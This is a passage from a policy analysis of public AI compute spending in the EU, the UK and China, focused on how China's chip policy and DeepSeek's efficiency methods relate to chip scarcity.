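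CEPS, another Brussels think tank, wants the EU to focus on different software. CEPS (2025) argues that Europe will struggle to catch up with American and Chinese spending on generative AI but could compete with smaller, specialised models or with neuro-symbolic algorithms, which combine neural networks with explicit rules. It proposes adjusting the gigafactory plan rather than abandoning it. Researchers would still need compute to test these methods, though probably not 100,000 chips at one site. The EU runs less risk of repeating Japan's Fifth Generation project, whose hardware suited one method, because gigafactory processors can run many kinds of AI.

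### Britain cancels, then pays more

In August 2024, a month after taking office, Britain's Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the previous Conservative government had announced. These were an £800 million exascale supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, able to carry out a billion billion operations per second, and £500 million for the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which gives researchers access to AI supercomputers, much as the NAIRR pilot does in the United States. Ministers wanted to save money rather than move it from machines to researchers, and said that their predecessors had promised the funding without budgeting for it.

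The government reversed course in June 2025. The UK Government's *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment* announced up to £750 million for Edinburgh, shortly after the prime minister committed an extra £1 billion to AI computing power. The government now justified the machine as a scientific opportunity that would give British researchers computing power only a handful of other countries had. Compared with the old plan, Edinburgh got slightly less and the AIRR got about twice as much.

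The UK Government's *UK Compute Roadmap* then combined these commitments in a programme of up to £2 billion and set a target of expanding the AIRR twentyfold by 2030. Even this is small beside the £44 billion of private investment in British AI data centres that the roadmap reports for the previous 12 months.

The delay's harm to researchers is hard to measure. *University set to host £750m National Supercomputer* (2025), from EPCC, Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, dates the new commitment to 11 June 2025, about ten months after the cancellation. University of Edinburgh's *‘Step-change’ for UK’s digital horsepower* describes the planned machine as 50 times as powerful as ARCHER2, the current national supercomputer. If it opens ten months later than it would have, researchers will miss computing time that ARCHER2 would need more than 40 years to supply. This exaggerates the loss, because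 the new machine will probably also retire later and may have better chips. Still, those later benefits won't help a doctoral student who needs the machine during the delay.

The cancellation probably hurt AI researchers less than scientists who run large simulations. It did not affect the AIRR's first machines, and the UK Government opened Isambard-AI in Bristol in July 2025. Together with Dawn in Cambridge, Isambard-AI gave AI researchers a working national service while Edinburgh's users were still waiting for a replacement for ARCHER2.

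### Did researchers pay for the machines?

The British cancellation comes close to testing the second condition, that hardware takes money from software work that would otherwise have happened. If the computers had been displacing research grants, cancelling them should have freed money for more grants. It freed none, because the money for the computers had never been in the budget.

When the government restored the money, it also funded some support for people. Under the roadmap, planned National Supercomputing Centres will prepare datasets, write software and train users, and UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, is also paying for skills and access. The enlarged programme therefore supports both machines and researchers, but mostly machines. If the government spends what it has announced, Edinburgh and the AIRR will account for at least £1.75 billion of the £2 billion, leaving no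 more than about £250 million for everything else. The industry association techUK welcomed the roadmap but complained that it gave too little detail on how the government would bring together scattered talent and infrastructure.

The EU's new rules for EuroHPC JU moved €160 million to it from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, but none of this money came from AI software research. It had been set aside for quantum technology, and the Council of the European Union (2025) describes safeguards that reserve it for quantum research at the same funding rates as before. If these safeguards hold, a different body will manage the grants, but researchers will not lose any funding.

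The gigafactories still have an opportunity cost. The €1 billion that the EU has firmly committed could pay 2,000 researchers for five years, at €100,000 a year each. Those researchers would need computers too, so the best use of the money is probably a mix of both. The EU also has not shown that it would otherwise have hired them. The choice will be more direct in the 2028 to 2034 budget, which would fund both the remaining €4 billion for gigafactories and the EU's research grants.

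## China's push for domestic chips and its effect on AI laboratories

China wants its AI companies to depend on American chips as little as possible, whereas Europe plans to use mostly American chips in its public AI computers. The Chinese government therefore pays for domestic chips, presses companies to use them and restricts imports. This policy can slow software work more directly than a factory subsidy does, because it changes the machines that AI researchers use.

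### Money for chips and for computing time

China's main chip fund, the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, buys stakes in chip makers and their suppliers. The government set it up in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan and added a second round of about 204 billion in 2019. The third round, launched in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), slightly more than the first two together and more than the $39 billion that the CHIPS and Science Act provides for American factories. Six state-owned banks supplied about a third of that money, and they probably would not have spent it on algorithm research otherwise.

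Chan identifies the capacity to manufacture advanced chips as the near-term bottleneck in Chinese chip production, and money is a lesser constraint. Export controls stop Chinese factories from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. The factories instead use older machines and expose the same layer several times, so more chips are faulty and each working chip costs more. As with Europe's chip programme, few of the engineers involved would otherwise do AI research, so the first condition for crowding out is only weakly met.

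Local governments subsidise the use of chips as well as their production. Since December 2023 the central government has encouraged "computing vouchers", which refund part of what a company pays to rent time in a data centre. According to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, vouchers typically cover 30 to 60 percent of the cost. Hangzhou has set aside 10 billion yuan for them over four years. The vouchers help AI software companies directly, and American start-ups have no national equivalent.

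Beijing's city government refunds 40 percent of the cost of computing on Chinese-made hardware and 30 percent on foreign hardware. After the refund, a start-up with a bill of 10 million yuan pays 6 million for Chinese machines or 7 million for foreign ones. The start-up gets at least as much for its money from the Chinese machines if they do no more than about 14 percent less useful work for the same bill (6 ÷ 7 is about 0.86). The higher refund does not make up for a 30 percent shortfall, or for the months its engineers might need to move their code.

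### Restrictions on Nvidia's chips

Unlike subsidies, purchasing rules may leave companies no choice. Business Today's *Can DeepSeek's Huawei powered V4 dent Nvidia's $5 trillion dominance?* mentions reported quotas for Chinese chips and requirements that companies pair foreign hardware with domestic hardware. In the summer of 2025, the government also turned against the H20, a slower chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. Fortune (2025) reports that Beijing moved to restrict purchases after the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the United States did not sell China even its third-best chips. Officials cited security and quality as their reasons, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025).

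In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much better chip, to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists conditions including a 25 percent tariff, independent testing in the United States and a cap on exports at half of what Nvidia ships to American customers. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

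Beijing then had to approve the imports, and it has not let most of the chips in. James (2026) reported in August, in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, that the first H200s had arrived, but that most of the allowance the US had granted each company, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland.

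Nvidia's sales to China were small by the standards of the data-centre boom. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. That is about 3 percent of what Amazon alone spent on capital projects in the third quarter. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent.

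The H200 chips stockpiled in Hong Kong are the clearest sign that China's preference for domestic hardware hurts its AI laboratories. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so the stockpile matches the combined minimum size of all seven planned European gigafactories. American rules permitted these sales, and Chinese companies wanted the chips. Without Beijing's restrictions, many of the chips would probably be running AI models by now.

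What China has gained in return is less obvious. If domestic factories already sell nearly every AI chip they can make, keeping out foreign chips does not increase domestic production in the same year. It may help later, because a guaranteed market encourages investors to pay for new factories and encourages programmers to write software for Chinese chips. China is gambling that the future supply will be worth more than the present loss, which is a bad gamble if the next two years matter most.

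Chinese laboratories lose less than the figure of 600,000 chips suggests, because they can rent data centres abroad and train models there over the internet. But on 16 November the Trump administration moved to restrict this access too, by limiting chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

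### How a change of chips slows software work

Huawei, a telecoms equipment maker, is also China's largest supplier of domestic AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. Moving a model from Nvidia's chips to Ascend requires more than copying files.

Researchers usually describe a model in a general programming language. Each step of the model, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, calls a *kernel*, a small program that does the calculation on a particular type of chip. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, comes with a large library of fast kernels that thousands of programmers have used and corrected. If the library for another chip lacks a kernel or has a slow one, someone has to write a new one.

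A young software library hinders a laboratory most when it tries something new, because the library is likely to cover mainly standard operations. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Hangzhou laboratory DeepSeek, explains that the model's unusual design would have broken down into hundreds of small operations. DeepSeek's engineers replaced most of them with combined kernels written in a programming language called TileLang. A researcher without good tools may drop an idea because testing it would take too long, and a budget would not show that loss.

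A training run can also become unstable, meaning that the model's errors suddenly jump or the run fails. One difficulty is that computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change its result. With only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and subtracting 1,000 leaves 0. Subtracting the 1,000 before adding the 4 gives 4. Training repeats such operations a huge number of times across many chips. When the errors jump on a new type of chip, engineers must work out whether the cause is the model, a kernel or a faulty machine. DeepSeek wrote its kernels so that repeated runs give identical results, which makes these faults easier to find.

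Slow links between chips cause another kind of delay. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, and its experts sit on different chips, so each chip must send data to the others and wait for theirs. *DeepSeek-V4* gives a condition for when a chip can do this without losing time:

operations per second ÷ bytes per second over the link ≤ 6,144

A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second needs a link of at least 163 gigabytes per second. If the link carries only 100, sending the data takes about 1.6 times as long as the calculation, and the chip is idle nearly 40 percent of the time. Huawei's chips are slower, so they can use slower links. But Huawei compensates by wiring many more chips together, as Chan describes, and larger clusters spend more of their time exchanging data.

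Good software can hide much of this delay. DeepSeek splits the experts into small groups, so that one group calculates while the data for the next is on its way. In general use, this method ran models 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as versions that did not overlap communication and calculation in this way. DeepSeek tested it on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

The engineers who adapt software to Chinese chips are scarce, and they could otherwise speed up models on the chips their laboratory already has. The first condition for crowding out holds much more clearly here than it does for chip factories. In *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chu (2026) acknowledges that adapting software to Chinese chips took substantial time and brought slow returns.

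Once good tools exist, though, others can use them for free. In September 2026 DeepSeek published programming tools for Ascend that it had developed with Huawei, according to Business Standard's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026). In December it released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run models on Ascend. Writing such software may also be getting faster. Ben Bajarin, an industry analyst, says in The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say* that AI coding tools are cutting the time needed to make software run well on a chip "from months to weeks". His estimate covers chips in general, and getting a large training run to work on Ascend may still take much longer.

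### DeepSeek's trouble in 2025

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model that it built on Nvidia chips. In August the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips after R1's release, and that DeepSeek had run into persistent technical problems while training the successor, R2. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a successful training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Huawei's chips for *inference*, or running a finished model to answer users.

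This account rests on fewer sources than the number of articles about it suggests. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) attributes the claims about official encouragement and the failed training to three unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. The Decoder and Semafor repeat the same story, so they don't confirm it independently.

Earlier, in June, TechNode (2025) had relayed a different explanation from The Information, which reported that American export restrictions on the H20 had delayed R2 and that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was unhappy with the model's performance. Those claims also came from unnamed sources. The two accounts are compatible, since a laboratory short of Nvidia chips has more reason to try Huawei's, and a failed attempt would delay it further.

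The Financial Times account is probably right in outline, because it is specific and fits what other reporters found about the hardware a year later. Feng (2026) wrote in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chips had done well at inference but struggled with training. Nobody has established how much of the delay came from Huawei's chips, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to Beijing's policy.

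DeepSeek also limited the damage by returning to Nvidia when training on Ascend failed. It could do this because officials seem to have encouraged it to use Ascend rather than forced it to. A strict ban on Nvidia chips would have harmed the company much more.

### What later models ran on

DeepSeek kept working toward using Chinese hardware. When it released V3.1 in August 2025, it said the model's number format suited domestic chips that were due out soon. Its V4 models followed in April 2026, and the claims about their training hardware conflict.

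| Model | Reported training hardware | Who made the claim |
|---|---|---|
| V3 and R1 | Nvidia | Press reports |
| R2 | Huawei Ascend, then Nvidia after a failure | Three unnamed sources |
| V4-Flash | Huawei Ascend for part of the training | Huawei |
| V4, before release | Nvidia Blackwell | An unnamed American official |
| V4-Flash | Probably Nvidia Blackwell | An analysis of the published model |
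| V5 | Huawei Ascend 950, planned for 2027 | Unnamed industry sources |

Huawei made its claim on the day V4 came out. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* reports that the claim applied to the smaller model, V4-Flash, and that DeepSeek did not specify whether it had also used Nvidia chips. Huawei did not claim to have trained the whole model, though it would have had strong commercial reasons to announce that if it had.

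The opposing claim is that DeepSeek used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than Hopper and which the United States bars companies from selling to China. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report that smugglers had taken such chips out of data centres in other countries and sent them to China. In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia. The official declined to say how the government knew, Arab News reported.

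The best technical evidence came in November, in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. A model's parameters start as random numbers, and training does not erase every trace of them. The researchers recovered these traces from published models and searched for the hardware and settings that would reproduce them. Six models that DeepSeek and three other Chinese laboratories had released since April 2026 matched Blackwell, while earlier models from the same laboratories matched Hopper. The researchers confirmed the V4-Flash match on physical Blackwell chips.

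The match shows how DeepSeek created the model's starting values. It is evidence, but not proof, that DeepSeek trained the model on Blackwell chips. Huawei's claim may still be true, since a laboratory can do different parts of the training on different machines. But if DeepSeek did most of the training on Blackwell chips, we can learn little from V4 about whether a Chinese laboratory can build a leading model on Chinese hardware alone.

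In June a team that included Huawei adapted V4-Pro on a cluster of at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. According to a Shenzhen government post relayed by Feng, the team updated all of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters. This was *post-training*, in which an existing model learns to follow instructions and carry out particular tasks. It was real progress for Ascend, but *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, is the larger test.

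V5 may provide that test. *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) relays a report from a Chinese financial newspaper, which cited several people in the industry. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, expects the Ascend 950 to be the main training chip. If V5 arrives late or performs badly, the case that domestic hardware is slowing Chinese software will be much stronger.

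### Venture capital and graduates

Critics also argue more broadly that Beijing's priorities drew investors and young engineers away from software. In November 2020, regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company. In April 2021, they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power, and in July the government barred tutoring companies from making a profit on school subjects. Meanwhile, officials promoted "hard technology", such as chips and advanced machinery. Investors and graduates could easily have concluded that consumer software had become risky.

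After 2021, interest rates rose and technology investment fell in other countries, so a fall in Chinese internet investment would not prove that Beijing's policy caused it. A fair test would compare the affected companies with similar companies abroad or with Chinese software companies that the new rules did not cover. If, for example, funding fell by 60 percent for Chinese consumer apps and by 40 percent for similar apps elsewhere, Beijing's policy would account for roughly 20 of the 60 percentage points.

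Even a well-measured loss in consumer apps would not show whether the policy had hurt AI, because it may have moved people from one kind of software to another. An engineer who leaves a shopping app may join an AI laboratory, and an investor who gives up on tutoring may fund language models. The label "hard technology" is also misleading here, since Chinese officials generally count AI as part of it.

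Chan's account of AI gives little support to the idea of a general move away from software. In 2022, after the main measures against internet companies, Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. This is only a rough check, because people who published in 2022 had chosen their field years earlier and many Chinese researchers work abroad.

The evidence on capital is more mixed. Chinese AI start-ups have far less capital than their American rivals, and China's treatment of Alibaba and Ant may have made private investors more cautious. But American rules have also restricted investment in Chinese AI since January 2025. China has set up a $138 billion venture fund, whose main targets include "embodied AI" (AI that controls robots and other machines). That money pays for software and hardware together, so it is hard to say which gains at the other's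 expense.

### Did China have a choice?

Defenders of the policy reply that American export controls made self-reliance necessary. China wanted a strong chip industry long before the controls, and it set up the Big Fund in 2014. But Chan argues that two rounds of American action sped up the push. The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC's factories and kept the most advanced lithography machines out of China. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them in October 2022 and again in 2023.

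American policy on the H20 and H200 has changed repeatedly, which makes this reply more convincing. A laboratory that plans a two-year project around Nvidia cannot be sure of getting the chips it needs, so a domestic supply is useful insurance even if the chips are worse.

However, China could insure itself without refusing better chips while they are available, by subsidising Ascend and still admitting the H200s from Hong Kong. The best argument for keeping the H200s out is that laboratories would otherwise never do the tedious work of moving to Ascend, because finishing the next model on Nvidia would always be quicker. If so, the policy must slow laboratories down for a while, because it works by making them spend time on the move.

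Another reply is that Chinese chips will relieve the shortage later. They made up 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90 percent before 2023. Huawei expected to make 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and Cambricon planned to make 500,000 chips. Chinese manufacturers aim to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years. Chan expects individual Chinese chips to remain well behind Nvidia's best, but thinks greater numbers and better designs will probably allow Chinese AI to keep improving.

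Ascend chips can help research before they are good at training. A laboratory with 10,000 Nvidia chips might use half of them to serve customers. If it moves its customers to Ascend, it can use all 10,000 for research and training. This only works if the laboratory adds the Ascend chips to its Nvidia chips. If the government takes away one Nvidia chip for every Ascend chip it provides, the laboratory has no more chips for research than before.

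China spends public money on AI software as well as chips. A national AI fund started with 60 billion yuan in capital. Under a January 2026 plan, ministries want manufacturers to be using three to five general-purpose industrial models and 1,000 industrial AI agents by 2027. American Affairs treats these targets more as signs of direction than as firm commitments, and does not say whether they will be met.

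Much of this money rewards the use of AI rather than research on it. Hangzhou pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for a product that manufacturers or heavy industry can use. A laboratory that wants to improve basic training methods may therefore compete for local subsidies more with factory applications than with chips.

### What the laboratories' leaders say

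Leaders of Chinese laboratories mostly complain about a shortage of chips. Liang told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. His company belonged to a successful hedge fund, so money concerned him less than it did most founders. Chan, writing more broadly, names both compute and capital as limits, especially for start-ups.

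In the same interview, Liang estimated that poorer software meant the best Chinese laboratories needed roughly four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result. He attributed a factor of two to weaker model designs and training methods, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. DeepSeek has since become known for its efficient training methods, but by his account, the software gap had made the chip shortage worse.

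Lin Junyang, who was then leading the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that serving existing customers used up most of Chinese laboratories' scarce compute, while OpenAI could put a great deal of compute into the next generation of models. If he is right, Ascend chips could help his researchers most by taking over customers' requests, even if Alibaba never trained a model on them.

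These statements support the argument that compute limits software research, although laboratory leaders have an interest in blaming chips when they fall behind. They are weaker evidence of Beijing's share of the blame, because Chinese executives can publicly criticise the American embargo at little risk but have good reason not to mention the import permits that their own government withholds.

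## DeepSeek: better algorithms under a shortage of chips

Leaders of Chinese laboratories complain about a shortage of chips, but one of those laboratories, DeepSeek, is famous for how much it did with few chips. In December 2024 it released V3, a model that roughly matched leading American ones in the company's own tests, and put the cost of training it at $5.6 million. Many people concluded that scarce hardware produces better software. If they are right, the crowding-out argument becomes much stronger, because plentiful chips would weaken a country's software research even if they took no money or engineers from it. Its laboratories would have less reason to economise.

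### How V3 saved compute

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. In most of its layers, a router picks eight of 256 small networks, called experts, and one further expert handles every token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. Training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama.

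A router can send too many tokens to a few experts, which overloads some chips and leaves others idle. Earlier designs discouraged this with a training penalty that could make the model worse. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a gentler method. After each training step, it slightly lowers the chance that an overloaded expert will be selected and raises the chance for an underused one.

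To produce the next token, a model also needs information about all the earlier ones. The chips keep this information in memory so that they don't have to process the whole text again. V3 compresses it to 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52. The saving matters most once the model is serving customers, because each chip can handle more conversations at once.

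DeepSeek trained V3 using 8-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic, while laboratories had usually used 16-bit ones. In theory this doubles the speed, but it makes rounding errors worse. Suppose a chip can store only 100 evenly spaced levels. If the largest number in a table is 1,000, the levels are 10 apart and a 3 is rounded to 0. If the 3 belongs to a small group whose largest number is 10, the levels are 0.1 apart and the 3 is stored correctly. Real 8-bit formats space their levels unevenly, but DeepSeek reduced the errors in a similar way, by dividing the numbers into small groups and giving each group its own scale. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit version's.

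The last saving came from code written for a particular chip, the H800, which Nvidia made for China to comply with the American export rules of October 2022. It resembles the H100, but the links between chips in the same server carry 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900, and the links between servers are slower still. V3's experts were spread across eight servers, and without special measures the chips would have spent about as much time exchanging data as calculating. DeepSeek's engineers therefore wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe, which lets the chips do both at once, as their code for V4 later did. They also restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the slow link to each server once, and the faster links inside the server carry it to the experts there.

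| Method | Measure | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Training arithmetic per token, against Llama 3.1 405B | 90% |
| Compressed attention memory | Memory per token, against Llama 3.1 405B | 86% |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Time for the main calculations, against 16-bit | Up to 50% |
| Communication code | Time per training step, against no overlap | Up to 50% |

Multiplying these savings together would be wrong, because they apply to different parts of the work and two of them are theoretical limits. The communication code also reduced the capacity left for calculation, because it occupied up to 20 of each chip's processing units during training.

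### What the $5.6 million covers

The headline cost is a simple product:

2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 per hour = $5,576,000

Pre-training took 2,664,000 of the chip-hours, training on longer texts 119,000, and post-training only 5,000. On DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips, that is about 57 days of work. The $2 is an assumed rental price. More importantly, the figure covers only the final training run, the one that produces the model a laboratory releases. It leaves out several other costs:

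- Experiments. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says plainly that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. To check its 8-bit method, for example, DeepSeek trained a model about the size of V3's predecessor, V2, on roughly a trillion tokens. Doing this once in 8-bit and once in 16-bit arithmetic takes about 8 percent as many operations as V3's pre-training, or some $450,000 at the same cost per operation.
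- The teacher. V3 learned part of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, and the cost table has no line for training that model.
- Staff and data. The figure includes no pay for the engineers who designed the model or wrote the communication code, and nothing for collecting and cleaning text.
- Owned hardware. The rental price charges for the chips only while the run lasts. At $2 an hour, the same cluster would cost $36 million for a full year. Buying the chips at an illustrative $30,000 each would cost $61 million, before servers, cables and a building.

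A competitor with $5.6 million could perhaps have repeated V3's final training run if DeepSeek had handed over the design, code and data, but it could not have developed the model from scratch.

R1 followed in January 2025. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, describes it as the same size as V3, with reasoning on par with OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek achieved this level of reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The $5.6 million figure is the cost of V3, though people often quote it as R1's.

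### The case that scarcity helped

When an input becomes scarce or expensive, firms look for methods that use less of it, which economists call *induced innovation*. In AI, the argument is that American export controls made chips scarce in China, so Chinese laboratories had to improve their algorithms, while American ones could just buy more chips. Chan told Congress that American companies work on efficiency too, but that it is a much more central part of research for Chinese laboratories, "largely out of necessity".

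The best evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who designed a network for V3's cluster that could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over 2,000. (China's own purchasing rules have since added to the shortage.) They also list design choices they made because the H800's links were slow. For example, they avoided a common way of splitting each calculation across several chips during training.

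DeepSeek was short of chips and wrote some of its software because of the shortage. Defenders of the scarcity argument also have to show that DeepSeek would have written worse software if it had had more chips.

### Did the shortage cause the gains?

According to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang visited DeepSeek for tech advice*, the hedge fund High-Flyer spun off DeepSeek in July 2023, nine months after the first American controls on advanced chips. DeepSeek has always worked under those controls, so there is no earlier period to compare. Washington banned the H800 as well in October 2023. If DeepSeek imported its chips legally, it had them more than a year before V3 came out, and the second ban mainly limited how many more it could add.

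A later increase in DeepSeek's chip supply is slightly more informative. *DeepSeek* (2026), an article on the Serbian news site Naslovi.net, reports a July 2026 statement by the company's founder, Liang. He said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 H100 processors, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. If scarcity were the main reason for DeepSeek's efficiency work, one might expect that work to slow once supply grew. But in September the company released V4.1-Flash, which needs about a quarter as much attention memory as April's V4-Flash. This test is weak because the design work probably began before the chips arrived, and 20,000 processors is still little more than 1 percent of what Epoch AI estimated OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

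Companies with plenty of chips had worked on most of V3's methods before DeepSeek did. Researchers at Google had described very large mixture-of-experts models by 2021, and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* treats one of these, GShard, as the traditional design. Researchers at Meta came up with the idea of training a model to predict more than one token ahead, which V3 uses to generate text 1.8 times as fast. Nvidia's software already supported 8-bit training. More recently, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) credits YOCO, an earlier design from researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University, as the inspiration for a change that nearly halves the computation needed to read a prompt. DeepSeek's achievement was to improve these ideas and make them work together at scale.

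Comparisons between DeepSeek and richer laboratories probably understate what the richer ones have done. Chan notes that American companies now share less of their leading research, whereas DeepSeek publishes detailed reports and much of its code. If OpenAI had invented an equally good way to compress attention memory in 2024, outsiders might still not know.

Chinese laboratories also did not all respond to the controls in the same way. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, released a few months before V3, uses all of its parameters for every token and needs 394 billion operations per token, over 50% more than V3. The controls applied to both companies, though Alibaba had more money, so it may have felt the shortage less.

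Part of V3's low cost came from a general trend, since the compute needed for a given performance was falling at other laboratories too. Suppose it falls by two-thirds a year, a hypothetical but not extreme rate. It would then fall by about 37 percent in the five months between Llama 3.1 405B and V3. V3 used 90 percent less arithmetic per token than Llama, far more than this trend would explain, but much of the difference comes from Meta's decision not to use a mixture of experts. GPT-4o would be a fairer comparison because V3 roughly matched its performance, but OpenAI has not published what GPT-4o cost to train.

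DeepSeek's success has other explanations besides scarcity. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, credits High-Flyer's background in automated trading, where engineers had learned to schedule work and manage memory carefully. Chan lists smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and distillation from American models among the reasons Chinese laboratories stay close to their American rivals. He thinks distillation cannot fully explain their progress, but any savings it brought depended on the large training runs behind the American models.

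Hardware limits also led DeepSeek to drop some ideas. Its engineers devised a new number format for sending data between chips, and in tests on models of about 7 billion parameters it was more accurate than the standard 8-bit formats. They dropped it because converting numbers to and from the format on Nvidia's chips could have added 50 to 100 percent overhead to the exchange. They also called exhaustive tests on full-sized models prohibitively expensive and relied mostly on tests of small ones.

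The shortage probably changed what DeepSeek worked on more than how much it invented. The clearest sign is that the newer models, according to *DeepSeek-V4*, drop the limit on how many servers a token can reach but keep the mixture of experts. The limit was a workaround for slow links, and DeepSeek dropped it after changing how it divides work among chips. The mixture of experts is useful even to companies with all the chips they want.

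### Where DeepSeek stands in 2026

DeepSeek has since replaced V3 and R1 with newer models that are cheap but behind the frontier. In April 2026, *DeepSeek-V4* estimated the gap in reasoning at roughly three to six months. That estimate was based on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and American companies have since released stronger models. In September, DeepSeek (2026) announced that it was phasing out V4-Pro and would send requests for it to the smaller V4.1-Flash until V4.1-Pro was ready.

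V4.1-Flash compares better with Claude and GPT models in DeepSeek's own results than in an outside index. Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance* reports DeepSeek's results for an October update, which scored 77.0 on a software development test, ahead of Claude Opus 5 (74.0) and GPT-5.6 Sol (73.0). HK01's *黃仁勳辭職風波加劇不確定性 中國AI大模型迎至暗時刻？* cites the late-October edition of an index that the research firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. V4.1-Flash scored 32 points on it, behind Claude Opus 5.5 (58), GPT-6 Astra (57) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (46), a model from another Chinese laboratory, Moonshot AI.

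A gap of this size suggests that DeepSeek's available models trail by more than the company estimated in April, though index points do not convert neatly into months. The comparison is slightly unfair to DeepSeek because V4.1-Flash is the smallest model in its family. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports a gap on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge and on work with images. Ferreira (2026), in *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*, adds that the model is more prone to hallucination (stating false things as fact) than its American competitors.

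DeepSeek charges $0.59 to $1.19 per million tokens of output, depending on the time of day. GPT-5.6 Sol costs $20 and Claude Opus 5 costs $25, or 17 to 42 times as much. These prices reflect profit margins and competition as well as the cost of computing. Lee's rough estimate is that DeepSeek's models may be about 10 percent less capable than the best American models at 5 to 10 percent of the cost. The prices fit the cost estimate, but judging by the Artificial Analysis scores, the capability gap looks larger than Lee estimates.

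### Why efficient models can need more chips

When R1 came out, investors seem to have reasoned that efficient models would need fewer chips. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) puts the resulting fall in market value at $589 billion. Less than two years later, the four largest American builders of data centres planned to spend over $700 billion in one year. Efficiency clearly did not prevent that spending, though it did not cause all of it.

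The investors' reasoning left out how people respond to lower prices:

chips needed = number of tasks × compute per task

If a better method cuts the compute per task to a quarter and people then run three times as many tasks, the need for chips falls by 25 percent. If they run six times as many, it rises by 50 percent. Economists call this increase in use a rebound effect, and it is larger when the earlier price had put off many potential users.

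AI agents are a likely source of such demand because they work through long tasks in many steps, repeatedly rereading the same material. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) lists DeepSeek's off-peak prices as $0.15 per million tokens for new input and $0.003 for input still in memory. At those rates, it costs 1.5 cents for an agent to read 100,000 tokens of a company's code the first time, and another 1.5 cents in total for the next 50 readings. These prices may make it worthwhile to run jobs that were too expensive at American prices.

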